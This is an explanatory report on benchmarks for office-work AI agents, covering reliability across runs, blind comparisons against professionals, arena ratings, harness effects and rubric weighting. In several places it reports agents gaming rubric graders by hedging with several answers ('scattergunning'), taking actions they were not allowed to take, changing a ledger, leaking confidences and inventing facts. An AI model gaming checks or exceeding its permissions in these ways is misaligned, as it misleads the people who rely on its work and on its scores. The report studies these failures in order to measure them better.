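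A check can work as written and still require something no professional would expect, so two reviewers read almost every task. They found the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews. A separate quality-control team judged checks fair in 501 of 562 ratings. The researchers revised the tasks after each review, so the final version may have a smaller share of unfair checks.

However, the tasks are not a random sample of office work. Coding agents generated 3,354 candidates, and the researchers kept 100 that at least one of four current models had failed at least once. This filter probably lowers the scores and may favor models other than those four.

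### What the agents did with other people's decisions

Barres and colleagues ran eleven models, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort, three times on every task. On average the models passed 92.8 percent of the technical checks but only 69.7 percent of the organizational ones. They did worst on organizational checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence or raising a colleague's mistake in private, passing 61.3 percent. A language model sorted the checks into technical and organizational, and one of the researchers corrected the labels, so the exact division is debatable. But the gap appeared in all 20 combinations of model and effort, and it remained when the researchers divided the checks in other ways.

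The most common failure of discretion was revealing a secret while refusing to share it. In an invented example, someone asks whether a colleague is leaving, and the agent replies that it can't discuss her plans before Friday's announcement.

In the nine models tested at two levels of reasoning effort, the higher level cut failures to do something required by 30 percent, but cut failures to hold back by only 10 percent. Barres and colleagues also compared pass rates with an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. Across 15 models, the correlation was 0.30 for checks of keeping confidences and 0.87 for all other checks. The lower figure is uncertain because it rests on just 36 checks, but it is a reason to test separately whether models keep confidences instead of assuming that more capable models do so better.

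Overall scores have risen quickly. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, passed 20.3 percent of the tasks on a single run, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, passed 68.2 percent.

### Once in three tries, or every time

Barres and colleagues put more weight on whether an agent succeeds every time than on its single-run score, because the advertiser has already read the first email. They therefore report pass^k (success in all *k* runs) alongside pass@k (success in at least one). If an agent has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent run, then for that task

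pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has an 80 percent chance of succeeding on each of three runs, pass@3 is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent, and pass^3 is 0.8³, or 51.2 percent.

Among the 94 CoworkerBench tasks for which GPT-6.2 Astra had three graded runs, it solved 84.0 percent at least once and 50.0 percent every time. Its single-run score was 68.2 percent. If it had that chance of solving every task, the figures would be 96.8 and 31.7 percent. The actual figures are closer together because its chance of success varies by task, so they can't be calculated from the single-run score alone. It solved 47 tasks every time, 15 never and 32 only sometimes. For half of those 32, a failing run included an action the agent was not allowed to take.

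The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. At their highest effort, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71 percent of tasks at least once and GPT-6 Astra 61 percent. But Opus 5.5 solved 24 percent of tasks every time, and GPT-6 Astra 40 percent. If someone will read three drafts and pick the best, Opus 5.5 might be the better choice, but not for sending emails to customers unsupervised.

### Professionals on the same workdays

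To see how people would do, Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals work through 36 of the tasks, for a total of 254 workdays. Participants working alone met 39.6 percent of the checks and passed 6.2 percent of their workdays outright. An AI assistant raised the share of checks a participant met by about 20 percentage points.

For a direct comparison with agents, the researchers used 186 of these workdays, on 27 tasks. Participants had the assistant on 126 of them.

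| Kind of check | Number of checks | Participants | Average agent | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 61 | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Organizational, except discretion and fairness | 55 | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| Discretion and fairness | 20 | 56% | 57% | 80% |

The conditions were much harder on the people than on the agents. The people were new to the company, and their clock ran eight times faster than real time. Someone who spent a minute reading a contract lost eight minutes of the workday, while an agent could read the same contract in a single turn that counted as 30 seconds. Asked about 286 checks they had missed, participants said they would have met, or probably would have met, 204 of them in their own jobs. They may have overestimated themselves, but people usually know whose approval they need at their own company.

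So the table doesn't show that agents are better than professionals at the professionals' own jobs. It is also unclear whether people catch up with the average agent on discretion. With only 20 checks, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 points in the people's favor to 15 points in the agent's. Time pressure may also have hurt people less on these checks, since keeping a secret takes less time than updating a schedule.

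The participants found the workdays fairly realistic, rating them 3.8 out of 5 on average. But because so few workdays passed outright, the researchers' reference run is still the main evidence that a task can be done, and the study provides little evidence of how often an experienced employee would pass.

### What simulated colleagues may get wrong

Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated coworkers may be more cooperative or patient than people. A real sales manager might ignore the agent's email for two days, misread it or hold a grudge over last month's schedule. Testing with simulated coworkers could therefore make an agent look better at getting answers and approvals than it is.

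The controls that make the workday repeatable also remove some of what happens in a real office. A message from one coworker never prompts another to act, so gossip can't spread on its own. If the agent tells an editor that a presenter is leaving, the editor won't mention it to the presenter. Each task also ends after one day, too soon for a customer the agent misled to stop trusting the company.

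Agents' scores might also depend on which model plays the coworkers. Barres and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changing the simulated people changed agents' scores. To check their own benchmark, they ran three agents on 30 tasks with coworkers played by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as in the main results, and then by two other models. They found no statistically significant change in any agent's score, but with so few tasks, the test could have missed a difference of several points. Kimi K3.1's score fell by 14.4 points when one of the other models played the coworkers, but it also differed by 12.2 points between two sets of runs with the same coworkers.

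The researchers also found coworkers breaking the rules of their roles in a way that could affect a check, but in only 2.9 percent of the graded runs. None of these tests compared the coworkers with people. If all three language models were more patient than a real sales manager, swapping one for another wouldn't show it.

### How the harness changes a score

For *HarnessTax* (2026), researchers from Arena and the University of California, Berkeley, ran seven coding models in three harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI and a more basic one called Pi. Arena reports that the choice of harness can change the cost considerably even when success rates are similar. The same model cost up to five times as much in one harness as in another.

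Some of the models may have had little room to improve. Fuentes Leone (2026), in *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness*, notes that Claude Fable 5 had a pass rate of about 97 percent in all three harnesses, though it cost twice as much to run in Claude Code as in Pi.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three harnesses, mainly on coding, and also reran each setup unchanged. Switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median was 13 percent of outcomes in both cases, according to Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*. But some pairings of model and harness stood out. OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

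The harness may matter more for office work. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32 percent of tasks in Codex, 22 percent in Goose, 21 percent in Pi and 13 percent in Qwen Code. The exact percentages are consistent with 77 tasks, which would mean 25 passes in Codex and 10 in Qwen Code. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap, but it might explain much of the smaller one between Codex and Goose.

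Patwardhan and colleagues' work on GDPval suggests that a harness can improve documents by telling the model to inspect its own pages. When they gave GPT-5 this instruction, without changing the model itself, the share of runs in which it inspected its pages rose from 15 to 97 percent. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent, and the model's win rate against professionals rose by 5 percentage points.

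Barres and colleagues also tested Devin, a commercial agent with its own instructions and tools, on CoworkerBench. Running Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, Devin solved 35.0 percent of tasks on a single run and 11.1 percent in all three runs. In the researchers' own harness, Opus 5.5 scored 20.2 percent at low effort and 47.0 percent at maximum effort. They didn't test it at high effort in that harness, so the results can't show whether Devin's harness helped or hurt.

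Finley and colleagues ran every model in DAYJOB in the same harness, so no model scored higher only because it had better tools. But a harness can suit some models better than others, as OpenCode did, so switching all the models to another harness could change the ranking. A company that already uses Devin or Codex would learn more from a test in that harness.

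## Blind comparison of finished work by professionals

One way to grade an agent's October budget memo is to set it beside the memo the analyst wrote herself and ask another financial analyst to choose the better one without knowing who wrote which. OpenAI grades GDPval this way, and its records show what such a comparison can measure and how much it costs.

### What a GDPval grader sees and does

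The grader gets the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables. For the budget memo, that means the ledger export, the four emails and two sets of files, one from the analyst and one from the agent. The grader ranks the deliverables by how well they fulfill the request, with ties allowed, and writes down the reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited additional professionals from each occupation as graders, and their pay didn't depend on how the models did.

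Each ranking gives the agent a win, a tie or a loss against the human. The researchers ran every model three times on each of the 220 published tasks and had three people grade each deliverable, which makes nine verdicts per task. If the nine verdicts on the memo are four wins, two ties and three losses, the agent's win rate on that task is 4/9, or 44 percent, and its win-or-tie rate is 6/9, or 67 percent. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. GDPval's public leaderboard reports both rates, according to Epoch AI, so a score quoted in a headline could be either one.

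### The scores since 2025

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original 2025 results, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this as just over half the tasks, then corrected it to just under half in the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Results varied widely by sector and file type. In government, retail and wholesale trade, the strongest models came close to the professionals, while in some other sectors every model scored low. Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 on plain text. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5's score by up to 6.1 percentage points. The researchers ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their developers' own apps but gave OpenAI's models a separate set of tools, so the scores compare models combined with their harnesses.

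The 2025 scores are out of date. In their ICLR slides, Patwardhan and colleagues put the top model at roughly 74 percent wins plus ties against industry experts, with several models above 50 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* lists 70.9 percent for that model. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 83.0 for GPT-5.4, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That table doesn't name the graders, so the roughly 74 percent on the slides is the newest figure that clearly comes from professionals' judgments.

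*The demand for frontier intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 2 December 2026, still uses GDPval and relates gains on it to how much businesses use the company's most capable models. Use tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). The correlation accounts for about 12 percent of the variation, and with so few departments it could easily be chance.

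### A working year for every model

Grading one model takes 1,980 comparisons (220 × 3 × 3). At a little over an hour each, that is about 2,000 hours of professionals' time, roughly what one person works in a year.

The true figure may be higher. In OpenAI's estimate of time saved, a grader's first review of a task takes 109 minutes on average, which costs $86 at the median wage for the occupation. If all 1,980 comparisons took that long, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. Later comparisons on the same task are probably faster because the grader has already read the files, and ranking several models' deliverables together spreads the reading time across the models. But professionals with long experience usually earn more than the median wage.

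The score is also less precise than the number of comparisons suggests. If all 1,980 verdicts were independent, a score near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. But each task has nine verdicts. If all nine always agreed, there would in effect be only 220 verdicts, and the margin would be 6.6 points. The real margin is somewhere in between, so money spent on more tasks would usually narrow it more than money spent on more graders for the same tasks. Repeated grading is still useful for finding out how often professionals disagree.

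OpenAI offers an automated grader as a cheaper stand-in, but its researchers still recommend professionals.

### From wins to ratings

A simple win rate works for GDPval because every agent faces the same human deliverables. When agents face each other instead, one of them may win often because it met weak opponents. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every agent a strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. If agent A has strength *a* and agent B has strength *b*, then

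P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Dividing the chance that A wins by the chance that it loses gives the odds, and in this model the odds equal e^(a − b). Taking the natural logarithm gives the gap in strength:

a − b = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If A beats B 70 percent of the time, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the gap between them on the log-odds scale is ln 2.33, or 0.85. Leaderboards usually convert this to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of log-odds is 400/ln 10, or 173.72 Elo points, so the gap between A and B is about 147 points.

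The model can also compare agents whose work has never been compared directly. If B beats a third agent, C, 60 percent of the time, its odds are 1.5. The odds of A beating C are then 2.33 × 1.5, or 3.5, so A should win about 78 percent of the time. In practice, a program looks for the strengths that make all the recorded votes most probable.

This works only if a single number can describe how good an agent is. That can fail when agents have different strengths. Claude leads on slides and GPT-5 on plain text, so either might win, depending on which kind of task comes up more often. The ratings also don't measure how good any agent is in absolute terms, because adding 100 points to all of them doesn't change any prediction. Leaderboard makers choose the zero point. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* fixes one model at 1600.

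Precise ratings require many comparisons. Kovuru and Jannu (2026) calculate in *CoArena* that when two agents are compared only with each other, the 95 percent margin of error is at least 681/√n Elo points after n comparisons. That is 68 points after 100 comparisons and 22 after 1,000. A hundred comparisons would be enough to detect a gap of 147 points, but detecting a gap of 27 would take more than 600. At GDPval's pace of about an hour per comparison, that is over 600 hours of grading for one pair of agents.

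A comparison gives less information when one side usually wins. The information is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the agent's probability of winning. This is 0.25 for an even match, but only 0.13, about half as much, for an agent that beats the professional 85 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest eventually replacing the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. That would distinguish the best agents with fewer comparisons, but the score would no longer measure how their work compares with a professional's.

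### Where the ties go

Suppose professionals compare two agents' deliverables with human ones, 100 times for each agent. Agent A gets 45 wins, 5 ties and 50 losses, and agent B gets 35 wins, 25 ties and 40 losses.

| How ties count | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| As losses (win rate) | 45% | 35% |
| As wins (win-or-tie rate) | 50% | 60% |
| As half a win | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Not at all | 47.4% | 46.7% |

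On the same verdicts, agent A can be ten points ahead of B, ten points behind or level with it, depending on how ties are counted. The win-or-tie rate is the right measure for judging whether the agent's work is at least as good as the human's. But readers who take 50 percent to mean equality will overrate the agent. Agent B scores 60 percent even though it loses more often than it wins, and by the same measure the professionals score 65 percent against it.

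The ICLR slides draw a parity line at 50 percent and give the top model's score as wins plus ties. Including ties makes little difference for a model at 74 percent, because it lost only 26 percent of comparisons and must have won more than that unless nearly half were ties. But a model just above the line could have lost more often than it won.

It isn't always clear whether OpenAI's win rates include ties. In their estimate of the time an agent saves, Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as how often the agent's work is rated better, and give 39.0 percent for GPT-5. But OpenAI later listed GPT-5 at 38.8 percent for wins and ties combined, which can't be lower than wins alone on the same data. The 39.0 percent most likely includes ties already. If so, GPT-5 beat the professionals less often than the paper's definition implies, though it is reasonable to count a tie as good enough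 to use when estimating time saved.

### Two agents on the same task

In GDPval, graders see only the finished files. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets people watch the agents work. A user chooses Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop, and writes a task, such as uploading a CV to a Slack channel. Two unnamed agents then attempt the task at the same time on identical virtual computers. The user watches recordings of both, votes for one or declares a tie, and marks whether each did the task correctly.

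The researchers collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after removing invalid ones and dropping the weakest agents. The 1,058 users included 821 paid participants from Prolific. The final leaderboard has twelve agents, all now out of date. Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1167 Elo points, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 1140, UI-TARS-1.5 with 1092 and OpenAI's Operator with 1064.

This ranking differs from those on benchmarks with fixed tasks and automatic checks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked above Operator and UI-TARS-1.5 in the arena, but below both on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, two tests of web browsing.

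At least part of the disagreement between leaderboards comes from what people ask for, so it doesn't have to mean that people judge better than automatic checks. Wang and colleagues divided 1,000 of the users' tasks by whether they resembled those in OSWorld, another fixed benchmark, and calculated separate ratings for each group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first in both, but UI-TARS-1.5 rose on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's.

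Voters also rewarded more than correct results. UI-TARS-1.5 did 49.9 percent of its tasks correctly and Operator 37.4 percent, but the 28-point gap in their ratings implies that UI-TARS-1.5 would win only 54 percent of their contests. Wang and colleagues find that correctness matters most, but users also favor agents that notice their own mistakes and interact well with the user over others that complete about as much of the task. Someone working alongside an agent has good reason to value these qualities, but a finance director who receives only the memo doesn't benefit from them.

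Kovuru and Jannu's CoArena follows a similar plan. Two agents start at the same time on identical desktops, with the same files, tools and time limit. Either agent may be a team of models. People who don't know which agent is which watch recordings of the work and look at the results. They can pick a winner, declare a tie, call both unacceptable or decline to judge. Because the agents begin soon after a user submits a task, a newly written task can't already be in their training data.

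The paper sets out how to run such an arena, but all its numbers are illustrative or simulated, so it offers no evidence yet about real agents. One example shows that a few hundred votes can leave the ranking uncertain. After 211 invented votes on five agents, the leader has 1140 points (95 percent interval 1073 to 1206) and the runner-up has 1050 (988 to 1111), so their intervals overlap. If only three people had cast those votes, CoArena would publish no interval, because each person's habits affect all of their votes.

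CoArena updates its ratings in two ways. After each vote, it moves the two agents' ratings by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. K sets how far one vote can move a rating. With K at 12, an agent expected to win 70 percent of the time gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 8.4 for a loss. These quick updates depend on the order of the votes, so the official leaderboard instead recalculates every rating from all valid votes.

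Neither arena requires voters to have worked in the occupation a task comes from. Voters who wrote the task themselves usually know what they wanted, but CoArena drops the writer's vote whenever someone else has judged the same contest. This rule guards against people favoring an agent on their own tasks. For the budget memo, though, it would discard the vote of the only person who knows which budget she meant.

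### Recognizing the agent's work

Removing names doesn't make a comparison blind if graders can still guess who or what produced the work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They removed the models' names from filenames but didn't edit the style or content, because that would have changed the work being graded.

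A grader who recognizes an agent's memo may mark it down out of dislike for AI or favor it because they are impressed that a machine wrote it, so it isn't clear which way the bias runs. Fixed pay removes one motive for favoring either side, and having to write down reasons may discourage careless verdicts, but neither stops a grader from guessing which work is the agent's. CoArena excludes any contest in which the visible text names a model, which would catch Grok naming itself but not stylistic clues such as em dashes. Evaluators could check more fully by asking graders, after they vote, which deliverable they think a human made, and then seeing whether those who guessed right voted differently.

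### Credit for looking good

GPT-5 gained 5 points when instructed to inspect its own pages, which suggests that formatting affects the results. The same instructions also had it check its files against the request, so formatting may not explain the whole gain.

Patwardhan and colleagues also used a model to sort the graders' reasons for their choices. Graders cited factual errors in 2.2 percent of GPT-5's deliverables and broken formatting in 5.1 percent. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 2.7 and 2.6 percent. Claude scored higher overall even though graders cited factual errors slightly more often in its work.

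These percentages include only the errors that graders noticed and thought worth mentioning. Graders can see broken formatting as soon as they open the file, but an error like counting November's rent in October takes work to find. The reported rate of factual errors may therefore be low partly because they are harder to spot.

There is a good case for letting appearance count, because it matters at work. A finance director wouldn't accept a memo with black squares across the page, even if the total were accurate. Graders also found failures of substance, faulting Gemini 2.5 Pro for leaving out a requested deliverable in 7.8 percent of cases, Grok 4 in 6.0 percent and GPT-5 in 1.4 percent. The comparison combines appearance and substance into one verdict, so a win doesn't show whether an agent did better on analysis or on presentation.

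### How good the human's work was

Beating a professional's work means little if that work was poor. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that 12 licensed junior accountants averaged about 37 percent on simplified tasks from an accounting benchmark made by Mercor, the company behind CoworkerBench. Their scores ranged from zero to about 90 percent, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

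Barton scored accuracy rather than asking for blind comparisons, but the variation among the accountants would matter in either design. GPT-5 reached about 69 percent on these tasks, so it would have looked much better than a professional if compared with the average accountant, and worse if compared with the best one. With only 12 people and four tasks, the study is too small to show how well accountants in general perform.

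GDPval's human deliverables probably set a higher standard, since OpenAI carefully selected the professionals who made them. Each professional also wrote the request for their own task, and so knew exactly what it meant. A second professional working only from the files might well lose to the first more than half the time. To measure how hard these deliverables are to match, other professionals could do some of the tasks and have their work judged in the same blind comparisons. If they won or tied 40 percent of the time, an agent at 47.6 percent would have done better than they did.

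### Winning with unusable work

A grader who must choose between two bad deliverables will pick the less bad one, so a win doesn't show that the work was acceptable. In Computer Agent Arena, o4-mini completed 15.4 percent of its tasks correctly and GPT-4.1 completed 8.6 percent. If their successes were independent, both would fail on about 77 percent of the tasks they faced together, and most votes between them would compare two failures. Claude Sonnet 4, at the top of the leaderboard, completed only 52 percent correctly. CoArena lets people call both results unacceptable but counts this as an ordinary tie, so two useless deliverables affect the ratings in the same way as two excellent ones would. Readers need the separate count of "both unacceptable" verdicts to tell these cases apart.

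GDPval is less exposed to this problem because it compares agents' work with an experienced professional's rather than with each other's. The follow-up ratings of GPT-5's losing deliverables also give some idea of how bad its failures were. About 3 percent of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong if used. GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of its comparisons, so a little under 2 percent of all its deliverables would be catastrophic if the rated ones are typical of its losses. In another 23 percent of the ratings, the new grader disagreed with the original verdict and preferred GPT-5's work to the human's.

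But Patwardhan and colleagues collected these ratings only for deliverables that had lost. If an agent's memo missed the rent invoice but still beat the analyst's because of its clean chart, nobody would rate how much harm the memo could do.

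## Grading against criteria written by professionals

A grader, usually an AI judge, marks each criterion in a rubric separately, so a rubric can show whether the agent noticed the email about the rent when it wrote the budget memo. A blind comparison shows only whether a grader prefers the agent's memo to the analyst's.

### Turning professional standards into criteria

APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, has 480 tasks. Each has one to ten grading criteria, with an average of about four. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues explain in *APEX-Agents* (2026) that each criterion is a brief statement that a grader can mark true or false on its own. The experts who wrote the criteria included only what is essential to the task.

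Before writing the tasks, the experts simulated 33 projects, which the paper calls worlds. In each one, a team took roles such as partner and analyst and worked for five to ten days, with one expert playing the customer. The emails, spreadsheets and slides they produced became the world's files, with an average of 166 per world. The experts then wrote tasks that depend on those files. For each task, they also made a correct answer and graded it against their own rubric, because if a correct answer fails, something is wrong with the rubric.

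In 422 of the 480 tasks, the agent only has to send a message, such as one giving a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places. Finding the number may take many steps, but the rubric can be very short. A memo needs more criteria, and some will matter more than others.

Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *OfficeTown*, a benchmark with tasks from simulated organizations, use four levels of importance. Failing a critical criterion makes the work essentially unusable, and failing a major one makes it much less useful. Minor criteria don't affect the core of the work, and optional ones are refinements. The levels have weights of 25, 13, 7 and 3, and criteria in the same group share a weight equally. Here is a short rubric for the budget memo, treating each level as one group:

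| Criterion | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Concludes that October spending was $18,000 under budget | Critical | 12.5 |
| The agent left the ledger unchanged | Critical | 12.5 |
| Explains that the $48,000 rent invoice is for November | Major | 4.3 |
| Says which budget it uses for the comparison | Major | 4.3 |
| Spreadsheet totals update when someone corrects a line | Major | 4.3 |
| Is no longer than two pages | Minor | 7 |
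| Shows the largest differences in a chart or table | Optional | 3 |

Because criteria at the same level share a weight, the page limit, as the only minor criterion, oddly counts for more than any major one. Adding a third critical criterion would also reduce the weight of the other two.

### What a second expert looks for

The analyst may not notice the assumptions in her rubric. Suppose an accountant reviews it and asks why the rent has to count toward November. Some companies record a cost when they pay it, so "$30,000 over budget" could be the right answer there. The analyst can then add her company's accounting policy to the folder, which settles the question, or rewrite the criterion to accept either answer.

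To find such problems, Vidgen and colleagues had 96 of the tasks done from scratch by experts who had not written or reviewed them. This exposed a minor problem with the instructions, the rubric or other details in 10 percent of the tasks. The researchers fixed these problems and made the same kinds of fixes in the remaining tasks.

OfficeTown's experts reviewed rubrics without doing the tasks, which let them cover many more tasks. A language model drafted the criteria from each task and its files, and a model-based review then checked them for errors and omissions. Next, 71 experts examined 32,274 criteria for 1,051 candidate tasks and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them. If each recommendation concerned a different criterion, the experts wanted to change about 12 percent of the criteria.

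The other 88 percent may not all have been sound. The experts could also point out missing requirements, but it is easier to spot a mistake in a finished list than to notice what is missing. The numbers also describe the candidates rather than the final benchmark, which has 406 tasks and 4,836 criteria. Twelve of those tasks have no expert review on record, and the researchers adapted tasks and criteria after the expert review, without a new one.

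Among other things, OfficeTown's reviewers looked for criteria that rule out valid solutions. For example, the budget rubric accepts either a bar chart or a clear table, because requiring a chart would needlessly fail a memo with a clear table.

Criteria can also be too loose. In July 2026, Mercor found that models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers at once, which Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues call "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (2026). An agent might write that October was $18,000 under budget, or $30,000 over if the rent belongs to October. This meets a criterion that only requires the right answer to appear somewhere, but the finance director still doesn't know whether the department overspent.

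Bennett and colleagues replaced the AI judge with one that gives no credit for a hedged item, and warned agents of this in the instructions. Experts also audited the tasks three times to make sure each had a single correct answer and the files contained what an agent needed to find it. Even with the warning, some older models lost over 20 percent on the benchmark's main score.

Penalizing hedged answers is fair only if the files contain enough information to answer the question. In one OfficeTown task, the agent has to reconcile accounts with differences totaling $1,117.50. One is a $42.50 difference in card payments, and the records needed to explain it are missing. The rubric requires the agent to leave unsupported conclusions open, so an agent that confidently picked an explanation would fail.

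### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scores

Once a grader has marked the criteria, the testers can give partial credit or require the agent to meet every one. Suppose that three memos meet all the criteria for the October budget except where the table says otherwise:

| Memo | Partial credit, equal weights | Partial credit, OfficeTown weights | Must meet all seven | Must meet critical and major |
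|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the email and reports $30,000 over budget | 71% | 65% | Fails | Fails |
| Has the right figures, but the agent moved the invoice in the ledger | 86% | 74% | Fails | Fails |
| Runs to three pages | 86% | 85% | Fails | Passes |

With partial credit, a memo that would mislead the finance director gets about two-thirds of the points. If the agent has to meet all seven criteria, a memo that is one page too long fails just like one that is wrong by $48,000. Requiring only the critical and major criteria gives the most sensible results here, but it depends on someone having judged each criterion's importance correctly. APEX-Agents avoids the problem by including only essential criteria.

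The two kinds of score move further apart as rubrics get longer. OfficeTown's have 12 criteria on average. If an agent meets each of 12 criteria 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, its average partial credit is 90 percent. But it meets all of them only

0.9^12 = 0.28,

or 28 percent of the time. With four criteria the figure would be 66 percent, and with 50, as in a typical DAYJOB task, half a percent. To complete half of its 12-criterion tasks, the agent would have to meet each criterion 94 percent of the time.

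Splitting a criterion affects only partial credit. If the analyst lists the invoice's amount, its month and the email as three separate criteria, an agent that misses the email loses more points. Its all-or-nothing result doesn't change, because it had to get all three right anyway.

In practice, failures on different criteria aren't independent. An agent that misses an email it needs for a memo gets both the conclusion and the explanation wrong. Failures therefore tend to cluster in the same memos, so more memos meet every criterion than if failures were independent. In the first APEX-Agents results, from January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash led with 24.0 percent of tasks fully completed and met 39.5 percent of a task's criteria on average. If it had met each criterion independently 39.5 percent of the time, it would have completed at most about 14 percent of tasks, even allowing for the 171 tasks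 that have only one or two criteria.

The top score has since risen to 84.2 percent, for Gemini 4 Carbon in late November, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Part of the rise comes from Mercor's September revision of the benchmark, which kept 240 tasks and specified them better. Bennett and colleagues say the revision raised scores overall.

The gap was much wider on AA-Briefcase, which covers four business projects that each last several weeks. A single task may require the agent to search hundreds of files, including emails and chat messages that contradict each other. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led at launch in June but met every criterion on only 3 percent of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50 percent. The strongest group of models met about 55 percent of the criteria that could be met using only the instructions,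 and about 40 percent of those that required five or more files.

It is hard to tell how much that 3 percent has improved, because the benchmark's headline number is an Elo rating, which only compares models with each other. The rating combines the rubric results with pairwise comparisons of analysis and presentation. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 1811 points and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1796, but their margins of error overlapped.

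On OfficeTown, Claude Opus 5.5 fully completed more tasks than GPT-5.6 Terra (50.7 percent against 39.4) but earned less weighted partial credit (67.5 percent against 76.1). If every completed task earned full credit, Opus 5.5 averaged about 34 percent on the tasks it didn't complete, and Terra about 61 percent. Opus 5.5 received zeros on 14 tasks because of evaluation failures, but full credit on all of them would have added only 3.4 points, less than the 8.6-point gap in partial credit.

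An office that wants finished work would do better with Opus 5.5. Someone who plans to edit every draft might prefer Terra, though partial credit is a poor guide to how much editing a draft needs. For example, the memo that misses the rent gets 65 percent, but the analyst would have to read all the emails to find out what was wrong.

GPT-6 Astra completed 74.4 percent of OfficeTown's tasks, the most of any agent. On average, it met 88.8 percent of the critical criteria by weight, but it missed at least one on 84 of 404 tasks. Under the benchmark's definition, missing a critical criterion makes the work essentially unusable, so about a fifth of the agent's work was essentially unusable.

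### Errors that cancel all credit

Testers can also give partial credit but withdraw it for certain errors. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes two benchmarks that do this. In one, agents automate work in business software and get no credit for a task if they do something the rules forbid. In the other, agents change the code of real software projects and score zero if they fail any check marked as blocking. Under such a rule, the agent that moved the rent invoice in the ledger would get nothing instead of 74 percent.

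Criteria catch only the errors that someone thought of in advance. The agent's memo can mention a $12,000 refund that never happened and still meet all seven criteria in the budget rubric. In its version of a benchmark by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, Artificial Analysis therefore also checks each deliverable against the source documents. Work that contains a material made-up fact gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. This check catches made-up facts that the rubric's author didn't foresee, but not a legal argument that looks sound and that a partner would reject.

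### Checking results with code

A program can check some results without anyone having to interpret a criterion. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach wherever possible. More than 250 experts helped develop the benchmark, submitting projects they had already completed, and engineers turned these into tasks with hidden reference files. A program might compare a spreadsheet's values with the reference, allowing a set tolerance, or measure how far the surface of a 3D model is from the correct one.

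Most often, the program first applies a pass-or-fail test and then scores quality. For instance, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they make the tool collide with anything, however accurate the finished part would have been. For the budget memo, a program could check that the October total is $582,000, then change a line in the spreadsheet and test whether the total updates.

The program would apply the same standard to every agent, at almost no cost. But it couldn't check whether the memo explains the rent invoice clearly or whether its recommendation makes sense. Sun and colleagues deal with this partly by choosing different tasks. They would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", for example, because nothing in the result has an objectively correct form. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, since a program can make the same moves in both versions and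 compare the results. Reproducing a game takes skill, but clients usually hire designers to make something new.

If a task's only proposed check is to ask a model whether the result looks right, the researchers send it back for redesign. A minority of tasks, such as those that produce video clips, still need an AI judge, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the result.

A grading program can also reject good work if its tolerance is too narrow or accept bad work if it is too wide, so a committee of experts reviews the limits before a task enters the benchmark. Checking the output also reveals little about how the agent produced it. In 34 percent of the public tasks, the main tool is supposed to be a program with a graphical interface, but agents often wrote scripts instead. That may be fine for a table of numbers, but less so for a design that a colleague has to keep editing in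 the original software.

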